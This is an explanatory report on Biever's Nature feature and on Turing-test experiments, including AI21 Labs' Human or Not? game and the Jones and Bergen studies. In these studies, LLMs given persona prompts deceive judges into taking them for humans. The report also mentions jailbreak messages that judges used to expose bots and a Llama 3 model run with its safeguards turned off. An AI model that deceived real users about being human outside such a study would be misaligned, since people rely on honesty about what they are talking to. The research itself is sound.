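# Celeste Biever's Nature reporting on whether people can tell chatbots from humans

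## What Biever's 2023 feature said about chatbots and the Turing test

*ChatGPT broke the Turing test* is a feature by Celeste Biever, *Nature*'s chief news and features editor, about how researchers should assess artificial intelligence once chatbots write like people. *Nature* published it on 27 July 2023 (volume 619, pages 686–689). These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Part of the article covers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human.

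The article appeared online as "ChatGPT broke the Turing test", followed by the news that a race was on for new ways to assess AI, and in print as "The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail". It covers both the success in the first headline and the failures in the second. Biever opened with visual puzzles that most people solve and GPT-4 mostly does not, moved on to the Turing test, then to the exams and benchmark questions on which LLMs score well, and then returned to the puzzles.

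"Broke" could mean that ChatGPT passed the test or that it left the test useless. Some specialists have taken it to mean that ChatGPT passed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) cites the feature among earlier claims that a computer had passed. Whether Biever made that claim depends on what the test is and what counts as passing, and people have disagreed about both since 1950.

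### Turing's game and its two versions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y and must work out which is the man by asking them questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might describe a woman's haircut when asked about his hair. The woman tries to help, but it is no use insisting that she is the woman, because the man can say the same. The answers are typed so that the players' voices don't reveal who is who.

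Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when the players were a man and a woman. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss.

Modern experimenters usually drop the man and the woman from Turing's original game. In the now-standard three-party test, a judge (Turing's interrogator) talks to a human and a machine at once and picks the human. In the two-party test, the judge talks to a single hidden partner, or witness, and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also described this version, in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, with a jury instead of a single judge. It is easier to run, and Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, give another reason for choosing it: the result does not depend on how human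 the other witness seems. Temtsin and colleagues prefer the three-party test because it is harder and is the only one for which Turing supplied a standard of comparison.

It is less certain that Turing wanted anyone to run either. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) counts four different pairings of players in the 1950 paper, including a machine imitating another machine, and points out that Turing never said how many interrogators a sound result would need. Turing also wrote that his question concerned "imaginable computers", not the ones then in operation. On this reading, he was varying the conditions of a thought experiment to loosen the meaning of "thinking". But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Gonçalves takes that as rhetoric, part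 of a call for research on machines that learn, though it can also be read literally.

### What counts as passing

The number most often quoted from Turing's paper is 70%. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The computer would therefore fool the interrogator in at least 30% of games.

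Turing's 30% figure was a forecast, not a pass mark. He introduced it with "I believe", several pages after giving his standard of comparison in the question about the man and the woman. In the 1952 broadcast he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. Unless he had changed his mind since 1950, he cannot have thought that the performance he expected by about 2000 would be a pass. Jones and Bergen call the 30% threshold arbitrary, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) rejects it as too low, since the eventual aim is a machine that nobody can tell from a person.

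Many researchers use 50% instead. In a two-party test, this means judges call the machine human in half of its games, so they identify it no better than chance. A rate near 50% can also result from judges who are guessing, or from an experiment too small to detect a difference. Jones and Bergen therefore also required that judges in the same experimental design recognise ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine.

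A stricter standard is to be judged human as often as real people are. In Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time. GPT-4 clears Turing's 30% and the 50% line but falls short of parity with humans, by a margin too large to put down to chance. Given equal numbers of each, those judges would have been right in 56% or 57% of games, slightly better than guessing. The strictest rule in *The Meta-Turing Test* is that no judge at all should identify the machine in a two-party game. Most humans would fail this rule, going by the 67% figure, and the paper concedes that it may be too tough.

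In a three-party test, the judge has to pick one witness as the human, so a machine with a 50% win rate (the share of games in which the judge picks it) has been chosen exactly as often as the people it played against. "Passed the Turing test" is therefore a stronger statement about a three-party result than about a two-party one.

Turing's own standard went unused for decades because it also requires running the game with a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran that game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Their interrogators correctly told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing. If that result holds in larger samples, Turing's comparison and the modern 50% rule require about the same performance.

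### The feature's passage on the test

Biever began her passage with Turing's proposal, in its three-party form, followed by qualifications from two of her sources. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, noted that Turing had specified few details. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, regarded the proposal as a thought experiment rather than a test to run on a machine, which is close to Gonçalves's reading. Mitchell was blunter when she told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that people say "glibly" that LLMs have passed the Turing test, "which in fact they haven't".

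Biever then turned to the Loebner Prize, the best-known attempt to hold the test as a regular contest. Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, set it up in 1990, and the first contest took place in 1991. Each year the most humanlike chatbot won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The contest also offered a silver medal worth $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in three-party text conversations, and a gold medal worth $100,000 for one that passed a version of the test requiring a robot body. No program won either medal, though the organisers tried conversations lasting from 5 to 25 minutes. Some in the field criticised the contest, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who called it a publicity stunt.

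The last Loebner contest took place in 2019. Biever's source on why it ended was Rob Wortham, a computer scientist at the University of Bath and co-director of the British society that had hosted the event since 2014. Loebner had died in 2016, and the money ran out. Wortham thought that LLMs would now stand a good chance of fooling people in such a contest. He was well placed to judge, but his prediction was untested, because no LLM of GPT-4's generation had taken part in the contest.

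Biever then wrote that other researchers agreed GPT-4 and other LLMs would "probably" pass the "popular conception" of the Turing test, meaning that they can fool a lot of people in short conversations. This is the article's closest statement to the online headline, but it is much weaker than "broke" because it is an expectation about a loose, everyday version of the test, and Biever attributed it to her sources. The 70% forecast fits this popular version fairly well. The 50% rule in a three-party game does not, and Biever did not say in that sentence whether an LLM could meet it.

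As evidence, Biever cited an online game by the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose players identified bots correctly only 60% of the time. The game was a two-party test with two-minute chats, so it is relevant to the popular conception of the Turing test but provides little evidence of how an LLM would have done against a Loebner judge with 25 minutes. Chollet was confident that he could always spot an LLM, and he and others disliked deception as a goal for computer science.

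Most of the judgements in this passage belong to the people Biever interviewed. The optimism about LLMs came from Wortham and most of the scepticism from Chollet. Biever herself gave the history, described the game and offered one opinion, that researchers familiar with LLMs could probably still win at it. She did not write in the passage that a machine had passed the test, and the evidence at the time would not have supported that claim. The following year, Jones and Bergen could find no earlier controlled experiment in which a machine had passed.

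### Biever as a judge in 2012

Biever had been one of 30 judges in a Turing test held on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, at Bletchley Park, the English country house where he had broken codes during the Second World War. The organisers promoted it as the largest ever held. The judges held 150 five-minute conversations with 25 hidden humans and five chatbots. The winning program, Eugene Goostman, fooled them 29% of the time. Biever reported the result in *New Scientist* two days later under the headline "Bot with boyish personality wins biggest Turing test".

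Goostman's programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who had a guinea pig and whose father was a gynaecologist. They chose the age deliberately, because a 13-year-old can plausibly know some things and not others, and a judge will forgive his grammar, especially if English is not his first language.

By 2012, Turing's forecast had already become a pass mark. Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) said that Turing would have considered a machine intelligent if it fooled humans 30% of the time, and that Goostman, at 29%, had just missed. Two years later, at the Royal Society in London, the same chatbot convinced 33% of another panel of 30 judges, a difference of about one judge. The organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first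 time.

Critics objected to the passing threshold and the test conditions. In *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber pointed out that the judges had identified Goostman correctly almost 70% of the time. He also relayed an estimate from one judge, Luke Hunsberger of Vassar College, that a judge might manage four or five exchanges with each partner, because the system was slow and the five minutes covered two simultaneous conversations. Other programs had already met Warwick's threshold. PC Therapist had fooled five of ten judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59.3% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011.

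According to a summary of Biever's 2012 report by The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, the AI researcher John Barnden suspected that any definite personality would help a chatbot persuade judges. He warned against concluding that personality gave Goostman its advantage without comparing two versions of the bot, one with its personality suppressed.

Researchers have since run a very similar test on LLMs. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-party experiment, published in 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular kind of person) and 36% without one.

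## The online game "Human or Not?" and what it measured

The 60% figure in Biever's feature comes from "Human or Not?", an online guessing game that AI21 Labs released in April 2023. AI21 Labs (2023) called the game a social experiment in its launch announcement and promised a research report. Five of the company's staff published that report at the end of May. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules, the design of the bots and the results of the first month, when more than 1.5 million people played and made over 10 million guesses.

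### The rules

The website paired each player with an anonymous partner, either another player or a bot, for a two-minute text chat. The two sides took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters, and the player had 20 seconds to write and send each one. At that pace, each side usually sent four or five messages. The player then guessed whether the partner was a human or a bot.

The site accepted only Latin letters and emojis, to encourage people to write in English, and it suggested random opening lines to keep the conversations varied. Players didn't have to register and could play as often as they liked. They could see how many of their guesses had been right, but not what a human partner had guessed about them. Jannai and colleagues withheld this so that players would have less reason to imitate a bot, though many did anyway.

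Nobody had a fixed role as judge or witness. Each player questioned the partner while also answering the partner's questions.

### The bots

The bots ran on several LLMs, including GPT-4, AI21 Labs' own Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere. The developers gave each bot a persona prompt with a name, age, job, home town and temperament. One bot was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro. She was prompted to be witty and sassy, bad at maths and unwilling to answer factual questions, and to write short messages with spelling mistakes and no capital letters. Some bots also had a playful goal. Adan, from Long Beach, tried to convince his chat partner that he was their future self and had come to warn them about a danger he refused to name.

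Many of these details protected the bots from questions that tend to expose an LLM. Since players were likely to ask about recent events, the developers gave some bots the date, weather, news headlines and popular tweets for their supposed home towns. They delayed the replies to imitate typing, and programmed some bots to leave the chat when a partner was offensive or the conversation became repetitive. They also told the bots to speak only English, but when players switched languages, a bot might still answer sensibly while denying that it knew the language.

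Players were therefore trying to detect LLMs posing as humans. Their scores give little indication of how easily they would have recognised ChatGPT's usual writing.

### The results and Biever's summary

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 60% of the time when their partner was a bot and 73% when it was a human.

Biever accurately reported the 60% and the authors' remark that this is little better than chance, both of which come from the paper's abstract, but she did not give the 68% or the 73%. Readers cannot interpret the 60% without the 73%. If players had also mistaken humans for bots in 60% of their games with humans, their 60% success rate with bots would have shown no ability to tell the two apart. They made that mistake in only 27% of those games. The article on signal detection in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes scoring only one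 of the two kinds of trial as a surprisingly common mistake in research.

Some later papers also reduce the game's results to one number. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) gives the interrogators' accuracy as 60%, although their overall accuracy was 68%. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) give the accuracy for identifying bots as 62% and at one point credit the experiment to Biever.

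The 68% is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many of the partners were bots. Together, the three rates imply that partners were bots in about 38% of games (between 31% and 46%, allowing for rounding), but Jannai and colleagues write that players met an AI at least half the time. If 38% is right, a player who answered "human" every time would have been correct in about 62% of games.

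### How well players could tell bots from people

A better measure combines the 60% and the 73%. Players judged their partner to be human in 73% of games with people and 40% of games with bots, a gap of 33 percentage points. They could tell the two apart to a fair degree, but they leaned towards answering "human" and so had a higher error rate with bots than with people. That lean may have been reasonable, because they answered "human" in about 60% of games overall, close to the share in which their partner was human.

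Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability from this kind of bias toward one answer. Jannai and colleagues did not apply it to the game, and the calculation below is original to this report.

The theory assumes that each chat leaves the player with an impression of how bot-like the partner was. Bots make a stronger impression on average, but some humans seem more bot-like than some bots. The player answers "bot" whenever the impression passes a personal cutoff. A player with a high cutoff accuses few humans but misses many bots, and a player with a low cutoff does the reverse. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impression made by bots and the average made by humans, in standard deviations. It is zero for a player who cannot tell them apart, and moving the cutoff does not change it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal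 detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A hit is a bot that the player calls a bot (0.60), and a false alarm is a human that the player calls a bot (0.27). For the game, this gives:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.27) = 0.253 + 0.613 ≈ 0.87

A d′ also gives an estimate of how often a judge would choose correctly when comparing a bot and a human side by side. The share of correct choices should be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations into a proportion. For a d′ of 0.87, that is about 73%, so bots would win about 27% of three-party tests, well short of 50%. Players also recognised humans about 73% of the time, but the match is a coincidence. The 73% estimate is slightly above the 70% in Turing's forecast, whereas the 68% that Jannai and colleagues compared with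 the forecast is slightly below it.

This estimate rests on the standard equal-variance model, in which the impressions made by bots and by humans follow normal curves with the same spread. Testing that assumption would require players to rate how sure they were, not just make yes-or-no guesses. Stanislaw and Todorov advise against pooling people unless they have similar ability and cutoffs, but the published rates pool everyone. If players' cutoffs varied widely, the pooled figure probably understates a typical player's ability. The conversion also assumes that a judge would learn as much from each of two simultaneous chats as from one chat alone.

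For comparison, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by an LLM. With GPT-4's answers, d′ was 1.36 when people had to pick out the AI and 1.10 when they had to pick out the human. With GPT-5's, the scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. These scores may not be on exactly the same scale as the game's, and reading a finished answer is a different task from chatting. Still, the game's score against bots of GPT-4's generation may have been lower partly because its design removed useful clues. GPT-4's story answers stood out mainly because they were longer and had fewer typos, and readers relied heavily on length. The game limited messages to 100 characters, and many of its bots misspelled words on purpose.

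### What players tried

Rudeness was one of the best ways for players to show that they were human. Partners recognised rude or vulgar players as human 86.7% of the time, compared with 73% for players in general and 69.2% for very polite ones. Players who made requests that an AI normally refuses, such as asking for help with something illegal, were recognised 85.1% of the time. Vulgarity also helped bots pass as human, and players identified vulgar bots correctly only 52.1% of the time.

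Typos misled players too. In about 26,000 chats where someone commented on spelling, players identified bots only 54.7% of the time, probably because they took the planted mistakes as a human trait. Asking about personal relationships, opinions or religion made almost no difference, since the bots had made-up life stories to draw on. Players who asked about geopolitical conflicts did better, identifying bots 68% of the time.

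Jannai and colleagues reported success rates with both human and chatbot partners for several groups of players, which is enough to calculate a d′ for each group as before.

| Players | Right about humans | Right about bots | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 0.87 |
| Very polite players | 80.9% | 52.2% | 0.93 |
| Players who discussed social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 0.97 |
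| Players who used AI-like phrases | 80.5% | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| Players who asked for things an AI would refuse | 74.8% | 64.9% | 1.05 |
| Rude or vulgar players | 76.2% | 63.6% | 1.06 |

Polite players often mistook bots for humans, but they were also the best at recognising humans. Their d′ is slightly above the overall figure, so the main difference is that they answered "human" more often. The rude players and those who made awkward requests seem to have been better judges. That doesn't prove their tactics worked, because people chose their own tactics and the rude players may have had more practice. All five groups score above the average, perhaps because a chat had to contain a certain amount of text before anyone could classify it.

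### The claim that 32% of people "can't tell"

AI21 Labs publicised the results with a different number, in a press release of 31 May 2023 headlined "32% of People Can't Tell the Difference Between a Human and AI" (AI21 Labs (2023)). VentureBeat, a technology news site, repeated the claim in its opening sentence.

Players guessed correctly 68% of the time, so 32% of guesses were wrong. The headline presents that 32% as a share of people. But someone who can't tell a bot from a human will still be right about half the time by luck, and someone who usually can will sometimes be wrong. If some players had guessed at random and the rest had never made a mistake, 64% of players would have had to be guessing at random to produce 68% correct guesses. If every player had instead been right 68% of the time, nobody would belong in the "can't tell" group. To find the real share, the company would have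 had to score each player over many games.

The company's post on the results also said that "68% of people guessed correctly" (AI21 Labs), but the research paper correctly refers to 68% of games.

### Limits of the experiment

The players were volunteers who enjoyed this kind of game, and keen players count for more in the results because they made more guesses. Players averaged roughly seven guesses each. Practice probably helped them, since Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found in their own online game that accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played. Jannai and colleagues acknowledge that the game made people more suspicious than they would be in everyday life, because they knew their partner might be an AI. A person who met one of these bots elsewhere, without warning, would probably do worse.

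The short chats had the opposite effect. Jannai and colleagues concede that the time limit kept conversations shallow and forced quick judgements. Jones and Bergen add that 20-second turns ruled out complex questions, and that players spent part of the two minutes arguing that they were human. They also object that the game had no baseline, so its players may have been inattentive. The objection is partly fair, because the game had no deliberately weak bot such as ELIZA for comparison. But the 73% for human partners is a kind of baseline, and inattentive players would not have produced a 33-point gap.

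A small rerun suggests how much the format matters. Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small LLM, in two-minute chats where the only partner was always the AI. With a persona prompt, the bot fooled 23 of 41 people. In a second version, people chatted with the bot and a human side by side for five minutes and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. The same bot fooled only 9 of 31. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear which of them helped people spot the bot. The two-minute version also had no human partners, so its result has the same weakness as the 60% figure taken alone.

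Some of the human partners pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases people wrote. The pretending could have lowered the 73% and made the bots look more human by comparison, but its effect is hard to estimate. When players used such phrases, their partners still recognised them as human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than average, so crude impressions fooled few people. More convincing impersonators copied replies that bots had sent them in earlier games.

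The published results also combine all the models and personas, so they include no separate score for GPT-4, the model Biever's sources were discussing. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of AI21 Labs' published prompts in their five-minute game, and judges called it human in 21% of 43 games, about the same rate as for ELIZA. One prompt and 43 games are too few to replace the missing score, but the result shows that GPT-4 with an AI21 Labs persona scored below 40% in at least one test.

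Jannai and colleagues list other limits of their study. They designed the bots specifically for the game, so the results may not apply to other AI systems. They sorted the strategies largely by hand, which involved some subjective judgement. Their players were mostly English speakers with internet access, and results varied by country even within that group. Among the countries with the most players, France had the highest share of correct guesses, at 71.3%, and India the lowest, at 63.5%.

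"Human or Not? A Gamified Approach to the Turing Test" does not list its authors' employer's interest in the outcome. All five authors worked for AI21 Labs, which sells language models and had built some of the bots on its own model, Jurassic-2. A high rate of fooled players was good publicity for the company, and the same people designed the bots, chose the rules and analysed the guesses. This is a reason to give more weight to later tests by university researchers who assigned judges to partners at random, though it is not evidence that the percentages are wrong.

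## Controlled experiments with GPT-4 and later models

Biever's sources thought GPT-4 would "probably" pass the popular version of the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began testing this within months. Their first results supported the prediction only weakly, but their 2024 experiment confirmed it. Newer models have since passed the harder three-party test.

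### The first tests of GPT-4

The first experiment was a public online game. Volunteers who had found it through social media questioned one hidden witness for up to five minutes, then decided whether it was a person or a machine. In October 2023 Jones and Bergen reported on 1,405 games, 260 of them with human witnesses. They had written many prompts for GPT-4, and the results varied widely. Judges called the most successful version human in 41% of its 79 games, below both 50% and the 63% rate for real people. They called the least successful version human in 6% of its games, ELIZA in 27% and the older GPT-3.5 in at most 14%.

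A later version of the paper, published in 2024, covers more games and a better prompt, lightly edited from the earlier winner to make GPT-4 less informal. Judges called GPT-4 with this prompt human in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66% for people. Jones and Bergen described the result as ambiguous. Players had no financial incentive to try hard, some human witnesses had pretended to be bots, and at quiet times a player could meet several bots in a row and start to expect them.

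The next experiment removed most of these problems. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through the paid research platform Prolific and registered their predictions in advance. Each person played one five-minute game. Some served as human witnesses, and the rest were judges, randomly assigned to question a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Both LLMs had a persona prompt describing a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, misspelled words and didn't take the game very seriously. As noted earlier, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67%. The rates were 50% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA.

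GPT-4 fooled about half of its judges, which is good evidence for the claim in Biever's feature that it could probably fool a lot of people. The judges it fooled were 73% confident on average, so they don't seem to have been guessing. Because the sample was small, GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 63%, but even 44% would be a lot of people.

GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would outperform it, but the four-point difference between the two models could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 had done badly with other prompts a year earlier, so the prompt may have mattered more than the model.

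### The three-party experiment

A lenient judge in a two-party test can call almost everyone human, which raises the scores of both the machine and the people. Leniency doesn't help the machine in a three-party test, because the judge has to reject one of the two witnesses. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of with a general idea of how people write. By the signal-detection conversion used above for AI21 Labs' game, GPT-4's 2024 results correspond to a win rate of about 40% in a three-party test. Machines did much worse in earlier three-party tests of LLMs, including the one by Temtsin and colleagues, where judges identified them more than 90% of the time.

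Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports their largest controlled test of this kind so far. They released a preprint in March 2025, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper on 19 May 2026. The paper cites Biever's feature as one sign of renewed interest in the Turing test.

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 psychology undergraduates at their university and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. The judge had a split screen with a human on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to question both. The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA. The researchers tried GPT-4.5 and Llama both with and without a persona prompt. After exclusions, they had 1,023 games, with a median length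 of eight messages.

A third study extended the time limit to 15 minutes. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the win rates from all three studies.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
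| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen again used ELIZA to check that judges were not just guessing. The judges chose it as the human in only 23% of games, so the experiment could detect a large difference between human and machine.

ELIZA is a weak baseline, and Jones and Bergen had conceded in 2024 that a critic could always ask for a harder comparison. GPT-4o without a persona partly provides one, because it is a modern LLM that writes fluently. Judges rejected it about as often as they rejected ELIZA. Some judges chose ELIZA over a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

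The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed is stronger than the evidence that Llama did. GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half its games in both groups. Among the undergraduates, Llama won 45% of its games, which counts as a pass only because it was not significantly below 50%. With 108 games, its true win rate could be as low as 36%.

GPT-4.5's 73% also means that judges could tell it from people in a statistical sense, since reversing every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that this isn't a failure of indistinguishability, because real people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and a witness can do better than most of them by fitting the judge's idea of a human more closely. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

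### How much depends on the persona prompt

Without a persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by about half. The no-persona prompt still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and it included recent news and the instructions given to human players. The persona prompt also told the model to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models.

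The drop was steepest among the undergraduates. Without a persona, both models lost significantly more than half their games in that group, but neither did among the Prolific participants. GPT-4.5 without a persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

One objection is that the credit for passing belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that an LLM without any would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. A developer could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Jones and Bergen accept that the gap reveals a real weakness. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

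An experiment in Finland suggests that this weakness has since shrunk. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their planned Turing test to an LLM and asked it to write the prompt. It produced much the same character as Jones and Bergen had: a student or worker aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, leaves sentences unfinished and sometimes forgets things. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. With this prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 passed their test. However, because the researchers had asked for a prompt, the model did not have to work out for itself that a good one would help.

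### Whether more time helps

The five-minute limit comes from Turing, but it leaves time for only a few questions. In the 15-minute study, 205 people played 396 games. Judges could not stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only just significantly above half, and Llama's 56% was not significantly above it.

Both models therefore passed again, but GPT-5's lower score does not show whether longer games are harder for machines, because the model changed along with the time limit. Llama and ELIZA provide a better comparison. Among Prolific participants, Llama fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, though one would expect drops if more time helped the judges. Within the 15-minute study, Jones and Bergen found no sign that judges did better in games with more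 messages. They suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might still be harder to pass.

### What judges looked for

In 61% of the five-minute games, judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined when he wrote of chess problems and arithmetic. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), so slang and a casual tone were well suited to persuading them.

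The most accurate judges typed nonsense, hit random keys or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as a command to ignore everything that came before. Few people tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges were also right more often when they had picked a witness as human for not knowing something. Showing too much knowledge can reveal that a witness is a model, and the 2024 persona prompt included an instruction for GPT-4 to show little knowledge of maths or languages.

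Some tactics for spotting chatbots, such as asking about human experiences, may have stopped working. In the 2024 experiment, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. In the three-party experiment, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The formats differ, so the comparison is loose, but a decline is plausible because LLMs learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as love and the feel of the wind.

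Judges also seem to have gained little from choosing their own questions. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave 50 people transcripts of two-party games played by others from the same student population. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original judges 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The readers judged GPT-4o to be human in 84% of its transcripts when its prompt called for informal writing and mistakes, and in 30% when the prompt was minimal. They recognised real people 73% of the time.

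People can score poorly at spotting chatbots because they miss clues in the text, as well as because the imitation is good. In their study of written answers about short stories, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typos. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Human readers did far worse, especially with GPT-5. The clues may be weaker in a live chat with a model that deliberately makes typos.

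### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones because LLMs learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. In May 2026, they ran a three-party test in which each of 36 participants questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 while also answering someone else's questions. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

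At the end, 17 judges picked the human with some confidence, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided. That is almost exactly chance, and it met the passing standard Segersven and Henttonen had registered beforehand. But with only 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The test also had no weak chatbot like ELIZA to show what the judges could detect.

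Many judges made the same mistake in their explanations, which shows that they were not guessing. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Many participants did not know that it had become easy to get a machine to use slang. Judges who relied on what they knew about LLMs or looked for signs of a personal history did better, but were still often wrong.

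### Imitation beyond conversation

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covered a wider range of tasks. People and AI systems captioned images, gave word associations, held conversations, named the main colour of a picture, listed the objects in it and produced patterns of eye movement. In 72,191 short tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges then tried to tell the human responses from the machine ones.

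The human judges did only slightly better than chance in the language tasks. When they read conversations, they recognised people as human 66% of the time but also took machines for human 53% of the time. The vision tasks gave similar results. For eye movements, judges recognised the human patterns 63% of the time and the machine ones half the time. More capable systems were not always better at passing for human. In image captioning, the model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of quality, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for a person's.

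Most of the language systems were older than GPT-4, but the judges were reading fixed responses from witnesses who were not trying to prove anything, so these results don't show that machines could pass well before Jones and Bergen's experiments. When Zhang and colleagues set up a live three-party test with GPT-3.5, judges picked the human every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI, and its answers differed from people's in length and timing. The researchers then tried a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards turned off. Judges made some mistakes with this version, though they improved as conversations went on.

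### Whether an expert can always tell

François Chollet claimed he could always spot an LLM because he knows how such systems work. His claim was much stronger than anything these experiments measured. If this knowledge helps, people who know more about LLMs should be better judges.

Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of LLMs or practice helps people tell chatbots from humans. Jones and Bergen found no effect of either in the October 2023 version of their first study. In the later version, which included more games, they found that both were associated with better judgement, though for knowledge the difference was mostly between people who knew nothing about LLMs and people who knew something. There was no benefit in the 2024 experiment or the transcript study, and none that was consistent across groups in the three-party studies. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users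 did better only when they had to pick out GPT-5's answer.

None of this tests Chollet's claim. The participants rated their own knowledge, and a student who follows AI news knows much less about these systems than a researcher who builds and tests them. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine responses more often than other judges did and human responses about as often. The experts were therefore not just readier to say "AI", and their knowledge seems to have helped. But they read fixed responses, mostly from older systems, and could not ask their own questions. Chollet would presumably rely on questions designed to make an LLM fail, much like the odd inputs that worked best in the three-party experiment.

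Knowing the topic may also help. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which an LLM had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used judges who knew the person being imitated. The team built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had it chat with that author's friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges picked the system in seven. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so it is still unclear how well people can detect an imitation of someone they know.

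## Why researchers in the feature doubted that imitation measures intelligence

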